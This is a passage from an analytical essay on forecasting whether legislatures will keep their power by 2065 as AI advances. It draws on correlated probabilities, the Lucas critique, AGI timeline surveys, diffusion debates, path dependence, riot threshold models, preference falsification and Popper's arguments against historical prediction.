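The third figure comes from 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.45¹⁰, which is 0.419. Each condition still has an 80 per cent chance of holding overall, since 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8. Experts asked about the conditions one at a time could give the same ten answers in all three cases, and those answers would not show whether the chance of keeping all ten was 11 per cent or 80 per cent.

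The mild-and-drastic version seems closest to the truth, because the same advances in AI would affect most of the conditions. Its overall probability combines two very different forecasts. The chance of keeping all ten conditions is 60 per cent in the mild world and about one in 3,000 in the drastic world. A forecaster would therefore learn a good deal about the other conditions from the first failure, which would not be true if the conditions were independent. If one condition failed, the chance that the world was the drastic kind would rise from 30 per cent to 82.5, and the chance that any other given condition would last would fall from 80 per cent to 54.

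### Whether one support is enough

An institution may survive the loss of some of the conditions that support it. Suppose a legislature's power rests on three conditions: the state needs taxpayers, soldiers can refuse orders, and surveillance is too expensive to use on everyone. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of lasting. If any one of them is enough, the legislature loses its power only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. It therefore has an 87.5 per cent chance of keeping its power. If it needs all three, that chance falls to 12.5 per cent.

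The table also includes a case in which the supports are partly connected. In this case, the world is equally likely to be mild, with each support having a 90 per cent chance of lasting, or drastic, with each having a 10 per cent chance.

| How the supports are connected | Chance of survival if all three are necessary | Chance of survival if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
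| Partly connected | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Stand or fall together | 50% | 50% |

The connection between supports helps an institution that needs all of them and harms one that needs only one of them. It also makes the disagreement between theories matter less. In the bottom row, the disagreement makes no difference because the legislature keeps either all of its supports or none.

In the top row, however, the estimate depends almost entirely on the question that rival explanations of modern government leave open. Someone who thinks a state will respect voters as long as it needs them for anything should choose a figure close to the right-hand column, while someone who thinks a ruler needs only one way to do without voters should choose one close to the left. The truth could also be a mixture, in which a legislature needs both enough time to debate and some hold over the government, through either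 taxes or soldiers. If each of these three conditions has an independent 50 per cent chance of lasting, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the two holds lasts, and the legislature survives with probability 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 per cent.

History gives some support to the more hopeful view. Sudden resource income reduces a state's need for taxes, yet it does not seem to have changed the political system of existing democracies. But those democracies still relied on human soldiers, and surveillance was still expensive. If any one of these conditions is enough to sustain a legislature, one that has lost two of them will look as healthy as one that has lost none, so its resilience so far may be a poor guide to how close it is to failing.

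### The Lucas critique

Even a well-measured regularity may fail when the conditions behind it change. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the large statistical models of the day could not show what a new economic policy would do, however well they forecast the next few months. The models were based on how people had behaved under the old policy. But people decide how much to spend, invest or produce partly based on what they expect. A new policy changes their expectations, so it also changes the behaviour that the models treat as fixed.

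One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Many economists thought that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas described a simple economy in which the pattern is real but the policy does not work. Each business sees the price of its own product rise, but cannot tell at first whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. It assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. Averaged over all businesses:

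output above normal = *θ* × *β* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here *β* measures how strongly businesses respond when they think that their own product has become more valuable, and *θ* is the share of an unexpected price rise that they put down to their own market. Lucas derived this share from how much prices usually vary:

*θ* = *τ*² ÷ (*σ*² + *τ*²)

where *τ*² is the variance of prices between markets and *σ*² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.

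Suppose that *θ* is 0.5, *β* is 1 and everyone expects 2 per cent inflation. In a year when inflation is 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above normal. A statistician with many such years of data will find a reliable link between inflation and output. If the government then aims for 4 per cent every year, people come to expect it, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and output returns to normal. Erratic policy would also weaken the effect of surprises. If *σ*² rose from equal to *τ*² to three times *τ*², *θ* would fall to 0.25, because businesses would attribute most price rises to general inflation.

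The finding that rich democracies rarely break down may be fragile in the same way. An officer who expects a coup to fail will not join it, and if nearly every officer expects failure, coups do fail. Those expectations formed when a coup needed thousands of people to cooperate. If a few people with control of automated forces could seize power, officers might expect something different, and a country's wealth might no longer protect its democracy. Lucas was writing about changes in government policy, so applying his argument to technology extends it. But AI could change both what people are able to do and what they expect others to do, and each change is a reason to doubt that past rates of democratic breakdown would still apply.

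Lucas thought some kinds of forecasting could work. He praised the short-term forecasts of his day, which economists kept accurate by adjusting their models whenever recent predictions had missed in the same direction. He also thought people's response to a new rule might be predictable if the government announced the rule and people understood it. On that view, the effects of a publicly debated law on police robots would be easier to forecast than the effects of years of unannounced robot purchases by different police forces.

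*The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) examined all the articles in a large social science index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence that the problem had mattered in practice. The paper's own example, the demand for money in Britain, withstood the critique. These findings are a good reason not to discard a regularity just because it could fail. They are less reassuring about AI, because most changes in economic policy are modest. Raising interest rates a little more readily may hardly affect what people expect, whereas no longer needing human soldiers would be a much bigger change for a state.

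Newer work partly answers the critique. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows that in a broad family of economic models, data gathered under one policy rule can be enough to predict the effects of another, provided the researcher knows how the economy responded to surprise changes in policy and to news of future ones. But the proof covers linearised models, in which doubling a change doubles its effect and separate effects add up. That approximation may be close enough for choosing between two interest-rate rules, but it would give the wrong answer for surveillance and automated police.

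A more general reply is that some regularities are more fundamental than others. A commuter who has driven to work for years can predict the journey time to within a few minutes, until a bridge closes. The old average is then useless, but the commuter can still use a map of the other roads to estimate a new time. Similarly, a forecaster of institutions might stop relying on the measured link between wealth and democracy and reason from simpler facts: rulers usually want to stay in power, people do less of something when it becomes more expensive, and those who would lose from a reform resist it. The economist Robin Hanson goes further and argues that much of standard economic theory would apply even to very unfamiliar societies.

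It is hard to know beforehand which regularities will hold when conditions change. After the Lucas critique, economists tried to build models from quantities that they expected to stay fixed when policy changed. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez (2007) tested one such model on American data and found strong evidence that these quantities had changed. Those describing how businesses and households set prices moved with inflation, which suggests that they partly reflected the conditions of the time.

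Deep regularities also tend to show the direction of a change but not its size. Rulers in 2065 will probably use more repression if it becomes cheaper and safer for them, as rulers in 1965 would have. How much more depends on what else restrains them, and estimates from a time when police were human are a poor guide to that.

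## Unknown dates, speeds and order of change

Someone who knew exactly what each change would do to a legislature could still be wrong about 2065 by misjudging when the changes will come. Several things about the timing are unknown:

- when AGI arrives
- how fast people and organisations take it up
- how long institutions take to respond
- which changes come first

Public argument concentrates on the arrival date, although for a forecast about parliaments it may not be the most important of these.

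### When AGI arrives

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, as well as superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of LEAP's eighth survey (wave 8), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered AGI.

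Under the panel's strict definition, the system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour for the same work. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

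AGI may not be what matters most, however. The panel also estimated how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would by then be at least as important as agriculture. Their other answers imply only a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with medians, but it also fits Karnofsky's point that AI could transform society without being able to do everyone's job.

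The panel's later waves covered other subjects. One was on risks such as rising authoritarianism, and a later one, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was on benefits. The newest dates come from other sources and are much earlier. By November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

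Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their forecasts largely because of that estimate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration that large by November at under 4 per cent. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they all now expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects other people's revisions, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and notes that many sceptics remain.

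LEAP's dates may well be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Something similar happened during wave 8. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before it closed.

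This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to adopt the earliest dates proposed. Eighteen months of fast progress is weak evidence of how long the last few abilities will take, and a forecast that changed so much in three months could change again.

### The delay after AGI

Multiplying the panel's answers together gives an overall chance of AGI of 20 per cent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Suppose AGI will visibly change legislatures, but only after a fixed delay. An observer in 2065 would see the change only if AGI had arrived at least that long before.

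| Delay | AGI must arrive by | Chance that the change is visible by 2065 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2065 | 60% |
| 15 years | 2050 | 40% |
| 26 years | 2039 | 20% |
| 40 years | 2025 | 0% |

Two people who agree completely about AI could therefore make forecasts about parliaments that differ by 60 percentage points. Someone who thought these four delays equally likely would put the chance at 30 per cent.

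For people who expect AGI soon, nearly all the uncertainty is about the delay between AGI and the change, so a more precise AGI date would hardly improve their forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2028, for example, the change will be visible by 2065 unless the delay is longer than 37 years.

The calculation is only illustrative, partly because multiplying group medians can mislead. Imagine a panel of three people:

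| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance of AGI by 2065, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Second person | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Third person | 90% | 75% | 67.5% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **75%** | **45%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 60 per cent, but the median overall forecast is 45 per cent. The delay also probably depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI comes late, weaker AI will already have put pressure on governments for decades, and some of the change may happen before AGI arrives.

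### How fast AI spreads

Part of the delay is the time people and organisations take to start using AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) describes the speed of adoption as unprecedented. Forty per cent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, whereas earlier technologies took decades to become widespread.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used a similar figure in a presentation at the World Bank, but added that people were using generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He put the resulting labour productivity gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about 25 per cent more productive while using AI. This improvement is useful, but it does not yet free states from needing taxpayers.

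Sarma and colleagues point out that flat productivity data can be explained both by people who expect AI to spread quickly and by people who expect it to spread slowly. A company that adopts a major new technology may spend years retraining staff and reorganising before it gains much, so productivity can stay flat or even dip before it climbs, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. Forecasters should therefore expect flat productivity in the early years of a transformation, but also if AI is slow to change anything. People who expect rapid diffusion add that present systems are a poor guide to later ones, which might learn a company's habits on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment.

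### How long Britain took to extend the vote

Institutions can take much longer to respond than businesses. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Parliament passed its first big extension of the vote 63 years later, in 1832, and still only about one man in five in England and Wales could vote. More men gained the vote in 1867 and 1884. In 1918 Parliament gave it to nearly all men and to most women over 30, and in 1928, 159 years after Watt's patent, it gave women the vote on the same terms as men.

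If AGI arrived in 2050 and legislatures responded at this pace, the first reform would come in 2113 and the last in 2209. An observer in 2065 would see a parliament much like today's and might wrongly conclude that AI had not affected it.

Other countries moved at different speeds. All Frenchmen could vote from 1848, and German men could vote for the Reichstag from 1871, when both countries were less industrialised than Britain. But the Reichstag could not dismiss the chancellor, so Germany had a popularly elected legislature well before that legislature had full power over the government. Some British institutions also responded sooner than the electoral system. From 1833, for example, government inspectors enforced limits on child labour in textile mills.

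A forecaster who uses the past as a guide has to choose a country, an institution and a starting date, and each choice can change the answer by decades. The forecaster also has to assume that industrialisation caused the reforms, which some rival explanations of democracy contradict.

### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make the historical timetable irrelevant. They start from the world's research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. In March 2025 they estimated that effective compute for the leading models, counting improvements made after training, was growing more than 30-fold a year.

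While AI does only a small share of research, its growth hardly affects the total, but that can change abruptly. Suppose human researchers contribute 100 units of effort, growing by 4 per cent a year, and AI contributes 1 unit, growing tenfold a year.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 104 | 10 | 114 |
| 2 | 108 | 100 | 208 |
| 3 | 112 | 1,000 | 1,112 |

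After one year the total has grown by 13 per cent, which might go unnoticed outside research. Two years later it is almost ten times as large. Extra effort does not speed up every field equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, while particle physics and drug development would still have to wait for experiments.

In a thought experiment that runs the past century ten times faster, 30 new states would write constitutions within a year as the European empires broke up. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would appear in less than eight months.

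If everything sped up tenfold, history would follow the same course in a tenth of the time. On the British timetable, the first reform after AGI in 2050 would come in 2056 instead of 2113. But many procedures would not speed up. During a five-year parliamentary term, technology would advance about as much as it did from 1975 to 2025.

Some procedures are slow only because of a rule. A legislature could abolish the 15 days' notice required before a drug regulator's meeting in a single vote. Others are harder to shorten. Jurors have to hear the evidence, and a study of whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. AI advisers could speed up the research and drafting that go into a decision, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thinking to remain a bottleneck.

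Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) confidently predicts that the vast majority of existing statutes will still be in force in 2030 and that lawsuits will go no faster. It describes a scenario in which AI finds new drugs by the dozen while the American drug regulator's backlog reaches a record, until the regulator does something drastic that the opposing party considers reckless. An institution that responds like this will look stable for years and then change suddenly, so its recent history will give little warning. The essay makes no confident forecast about governments in the 2030s because it considers politics too hard to predict.

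### The view that human change sets the pace

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another computer scientist, argue that better AI will not remove these obstacles. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and predicts that its transformative effects will take decades because each step towards them has its own speed limit. Researchers first have to invent a method, and companies have to turn it into products. People then have to learn to use those products, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

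Factory electrification shows why the last step can be slow. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, but this required new buildings and new jobs. Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developing them required experience on real roads, which companies could gain only gradually.

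In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish making a capability available from people using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. Offices and hospitals have used computers for decades, so AI often speeds up work that was not causing the delay. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Opposing lawyers may both use AI to produce more arguments without settling disputes any better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even self-improving AI would not remove such limits, because they lie outside the AI.

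Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take much the same position after another year and a half of rapid progress. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They say people who predict a century of progress within a few years often ignore this. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. But they also ask whether regulators could shorten trials by replacing some tests on patients with computer simulations. On this view, the delay depends partly on what governments decide.

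The objection is weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse, because slow institutions are central to their argument. They and Kapoor could agree that technology may advance quickly while parliaments remain slow. They differ over whether slow institutions will hold back the effects of AI or merely fail to deal with them.

Each side may be right about different uses of AI. A slow regulator delays a new drug, because the drug cannot reach patients without approval. But a company can replace its accountants with software without parliament's permission, so a slow parliament delays only the response. The same distinction applies to the conditions that may keep legislatures powerful. A government that takes ten years to buy anything will keep its human police officers for longer, because it decides whether to buy machines to replace them. Employers decide whether to replace other workers, and a government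 that reacts slowly will collect less income tax.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will be slow, their view does not provide a forecast for 2065. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because people's choices could lead to radically different futures. They also think users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while the reform of stuck institutions is much more uncertain. So a forecaster who accepts their view still doesn't know how long a legislature will take to change.

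Knowing the technical timetable may not help much with forecasting institutions either. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, published a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the scenario's technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but that most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree radically with Kokotajlo about how AI will affect society, largely agree with this assessment.

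### Observations that would separate the views

New AI abilities are weak evidence in this dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor have always expected capabilities to advance. They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their argument. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. METR's estimate is therefore some evidence against their argument, although an AI company has far fewer obstacles to using AI than a hospital or a court. Kapoor and colleagues are studying the same question with long, open-ended research tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

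Evidence from the rest of the economy would be more informative.

| What to measure | If AI compresses a century into a decade | If human change sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours in which people use AI | Jumps within a few years of AI that can do whole jobs | Rises gradually over decades |
| What companies have to change | Little, because the AI fits itself to existing offices | A good deal, and the gains come only afterwards |
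| Progress outside software and mathematics | Speeds up soon after AI research does | Stays close to its old rate for many years |
| Time from discovering a drug to approving it | Falls sharply, or patients and companies go around the regulator | Falls only as far as governments reform the rules |

A forecaster of legislatures would also want to know how long it takes, after a new use of AI becomes common, to pass the first law that effectively governs it. If this delay shrank from one use to the next, legislatures would be speeding up. If it stayed at five or ten years while new uses appeared every few months, legislatures would be losing control of a growing part of public life, even if their formal powers were unchanged.

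### Which change comes first

Two countries can go through the same changes and end up with different governments because the changes came in a different order. Social scientists call this path dependence. Order doesn't always matter. If one change takes 3 points from a legislature's power and another adds 4, the result is the same either way. But if one change halves the legislature's power and the other adds 4 points, a legislature that starts with 10 points ends with 9 if the halving comes first (10 ÷ 2 + 4) and 7 if it comes last ((10 + 4) ÷ 2).

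The effect of automated policing may depend on whether it arrives before or after a law that shares AI income with all citizens. Suppose wages collapse while the police are still human. A government that fears riots, and is not sure its officers would put them down, has a strong reason to pass the law. Once the payments start, millions of people depend on them and parties compete to protect them. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that early steps in politics often matter more than later ones because people build their plans around an institution, which makes it harder to abolish. When machine police arrive, the government will face citizens who have money and are used to defending their right to it.

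If automated policing comes first, the government has less to fear from riots. It may never pass the law, or it may pay only people who stay out of politics. Suppose the law has a 60 per cent chance of passing if it comes up before automated policing and a 10 per cent chance if it comes up afterwards. A forecaster who thinks the two orders equally likely will say 35 per cent, which is 25 points off in either case. By 2065 both countries would have automated policing, so a forecaster could not tell from their technology which of them had the law.

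Passing the law first might also turn out badly if it leaves citizens dependent on the state in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The speed of change can reverse the order of events. Suppose that a parliament takes three years after wages start to fall to bring an income-sharing law to a vote, and that automated policing would normally arrive seven years after the vote. If technology moves ten times as fast and parliament does not, automated policing arrives one year after wages start to fall, two years before the vote. If the law has a 60 per cent chance of passing before automated policing arrives and a 10 per cent chance afterwards, acceleration cuts its chance from 60 per cent to 10, although nobody's interests or opinions have changed.

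Laws can also lock in the assumptions of the year they were written. Hyperdimensional gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that would have applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Its writer thinks the threshold was out of date even before the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. He supported a later bill, SB 53, after new models convinced him that the risks were real. One of his readers replied that waiting is also risky, because AI politics may become so heated that a sensible law can no longer pass.

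Five changes can happen in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If some of the five may never happen, there are 326 possible sequences, including the one in which nothing changes. Ten changes have more than 3.6 million orders.

Most differences in the order of these changes probably don't matter. If the outcome depends only on whether automated policing or the income-sharing law comes first, a forecaster needs to compare only two cases, each covering 60 of the 120 possible orders. Some orders are also much more likely than others. Software can already read millions of messages, but no robot can yet do all of a police officer's job, so cheap surveillance will probably come before fully automated policing. It is much harder to predict whether a parliament will pass the income-sharing law before policing is automated, because that depends on politics as well as engineering.

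## How small events and forecasts themselves change the outcome

A government that fears riots is more likely to share AI income with its citizens, so a forecaster would like to know whether people will riot. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why riots can be almost impossible to predict, even with good information about everyone in the crowd. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Rioting is safer in a bigger crowd because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter, but people differ in how much safety they want.

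### A crowd of 100

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with the broken window, because nobody would be willing to be the second rioter. That change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would blame the first event on a crowd of radicals and the second on a lone troublemaker.

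The same thing can happen when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25, about four people riot if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone does if it is 13. A survey that measured only average attitudes would not detect this difference.

Chance also affects who turns up. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent and each crowd is 100 residents chosen at random. Granovetter calculates that 37 per cent of crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 per cent will contain one such person but nobody willing to go second. Just over half of the crowds drawn from this same population will therefore produce at most one rioter.

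Real crowds may be less sensitive to small changes than the crowds in the model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in each person's behaviour makes the model's outcome more predictable, probably because someone who acts out of character can fill a gap in the chain. Some crowds are also far from any tipping point. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which people paid more attention to their friends, the crowd with the missing threshold rarely produced more than five or ten rioters. The crowd that had all rioted before was much less stable, and most often produced only one rioter.

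A forecaster can also predict how often riots will happen without knowing which crowds will riot. If each gathering has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten gatherings has a 35 per cent chance.

The threshold model applies to officials as well as rioters. An official who is unlawfully ordered to close a parliament may refuse if enough colleagues do. If copies of one AI held those jobs, they would all have much the same threshold, so probably either all would refuse or none would. Someone who had tested the AI thoroughly might find their behaviour easier to forecast than that of a thousand different people.

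### Why 1989 was a surprise

People may hide the attitudes that a forecaster most needs to measure. In April 1989, months before communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran published *Sparks and prairie fires*, a theory of why revolutions are so surprising. His examples were France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1979. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, CIA analysts judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

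In Kuran's explanation, people who dislike a government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of pretending. In a simplified version of his model that gives these two considerations equal weight, each person has a score *x*, from 0 for someone privately content with the government to 1 for someone who badly wants it gone. That person openly joins the opposition once its visible share of the population passes 1 − *x*.

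Suppose everyone in one country has a score of 0.8 and everyone in another has a score of 0.95. Neither country has any open opposition, so they look the same from outside. But in the first country 21 per cent of people would have to openly join the opposition before everyone else followed, compared with only 6 per cent in the second. Discontent can therefore grow for years without any visible sign.

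East Germany had one of the world's most extensive secret police forces, the Stasi. By 1989 its agents were monitoring nearly 200 citizens' groups, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall*. Yet Drezner (2014), a political scientist who was in East Berlin that autumn, recalled in the *Washington Post* that there was "no inkling of a regime in trouble". He cites a Stasi estimate of only a few hundred activists in Leipzig. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann describes protests there on 13 successive Mondays, with more than 300,000 people at their peak. The Stasi may have counted the activists correctly, but its estimate did not include people who were still hiding their views.

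Most West Germans did not expect reunification soon either. In a 1989 survey in German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, only 23 per cent thought that Germany would definitely or probably reunite in the foreseeable future, up from 7 per cent in 1983. Germany reunited in October 1990.

Kuran accepts that causes such as inequality and repression matter, because without them few people would have discontent to hide. But as he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, many countries have the same conditions and no revolution. Dozens of protesters had set themselves on fire without effect before a Tunisian street vendor's self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. A forecaster could use the underlying conditions to judge which countries are at risk of revolution, but not to predict the year.

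The theory is hard to test because nobody has good measurements of private opinion from before these revolutions. Afterwards, people who had been content have a reason to claim that they always opposed the old government. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, said that a theory that accurately predicted future revolutions, including their timing, would prove him wrong. Nobody seems to have produced one, though that could also be because revolutions are rare and complicated.

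### Whether AI would reveal what people hide

AI polling could supply some of the missing data. Researchers already have ways to ask about opinions that are dangerous to express, such as the list experiment. In this method, they ask one group how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and ask another group the same question with a fifth, sensitive statement added. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40 per cent of people agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has admitted it. AI interviewers could do this cheaply with millions of people. But people have to trust that their answers are anonymous, which is harder if they think AI can recognise them by voice or writing style.

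AI surveillance might reveal a lot at first and less later. If a government began reading everyone's private messages, it would learn what people said to their friends. Once people knew, they would write more carefully, and their messages would become as uninformative as public speeches. In democracies, the secret ballot partly solves this problem by letting people express unpopular opinions at little risk. It would be less effective if AI could work out how each person had voted.

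Even perfect knowledge of people's opinions would not be enough to predict a revolution, because whether people act depends on what they expect others to do. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, a mistake about one person could change the forecast from 100 rioters to one. A ruler with good data might not need a forecast, since arresting the one person willing to start the riot would prevent it. Surveillance could therefore make revolutions rarer without helping outsiders to predict them. The philosopher Petr Jedlička suggests in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that a superintelligent AI might be able to both foresee and cause upheavals.

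### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought long-range forecasts of history were impossible for a more general reason. His target was "historicism", the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, as Marx thought it did. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument, which begins with these steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
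2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's basic reason for the second step is that people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what later generations would learn about growing food and limiting births.

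Popper argued that social science cannot predict revolutions the way astronomy predicts eclipses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought eclipses can be predicted centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same movements, while human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. He also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change.

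The argument is convincing for predictions about the content of discoveries but weaker for predictions about their effects. Nobody in 1970 could have described how to make a modern computer chip, but an engineer could have predicted that computing would become much cheaper. Knowledge influences history, but some features of history may not depend on the next discovery. Popper said he had not ruled out every kind of social prediction. He accepted that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

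Forecasting becomes harder if AI speeds up research. If a century of discoveries takes a decade, a forecast for 2065 has to allow for far more future discoveries than a 39-year forecast normally would. Some, such as a reliable way to verify what machine soldiers will do, could matter directly to parliaments.

### MacIntyre's four sources

In his 1981 book *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre built on Popper's argument and described four sources of unpredictability in human affairs:

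- **New ideas.** Anyone who had described the wheel in order to predict its invention would already have invented it.
- **Undecided choices.** People cannot predict a decision they have not yet made. A friend might predict it for them, but the friend also has decisions to make, and those may affect the outcome.
- **Strategy.** Generals and politicians try to predict their rivals while hiding their own plans, and they are often playing several games at once.
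- **Accidents.** William III of England died in 1702 after his horse stumbled, reportedly on a molehill.

MacIntyre accepted that some things about people are predictable. They keep to timetables, catch more colds in winter, and get more or less schooling depending on their social class. His argument counts more against predicting who will rule a country, or when a coup will happen, than against predicting broad tendencies, because the choices that millions of voters have yet to make partly average out, while a prime minister's do not.

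Accidents can average out across countries too. Suppose that each of 20 large countries has a 70 per cent chance of keeping a powerful legislature until 2065. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that more than half of the countries will keep one. If a single event decides the outcome for all 20, the chance is only 70 per cent. In 1989 events in one country affected its neighbours, and an AI system used everywhere could tie countries' outcomes together even more closely.

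### Forecasts that come true or fail because people believe them

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of forecast a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. McDonough argues that by publishing his theory, Marx gave capitalists a handbook for preventing the revolution he predicted. But as Jedlička points out, the theory also inspired movements that tried to bring the revolution about, so the same forecast may have both helped and hindered it.

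Forecasts may have weaker effects than polls. *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* reports an experiment in which researchers told randomly chosen Americans either how many people supported a policy or how likely it was to pass. Low support in the polls made people less favourable to the policy, while high support made no difference. The probabilities had no effect on their attitudes. The experiment covered only three policies and measured opinions, not actions. Someone who reads a forecast that parliaments will probably lose their power might keep the same opinion of parliaments but still protest, or decide not to stand for election.

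Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper published the same year, showed that a public forecast can sometimes allow for its own effect. Suppose there is an 80 per cent risk that a legislature will lose its power if nobody publishes a forecast. Published warnings lead to reforms, and each percentage point of published risk lowers the real risk by half a point. If *P* is the published figure, then:

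real risk = 80 − *P* ÷ 2

| Published risk | Real risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 80% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% |
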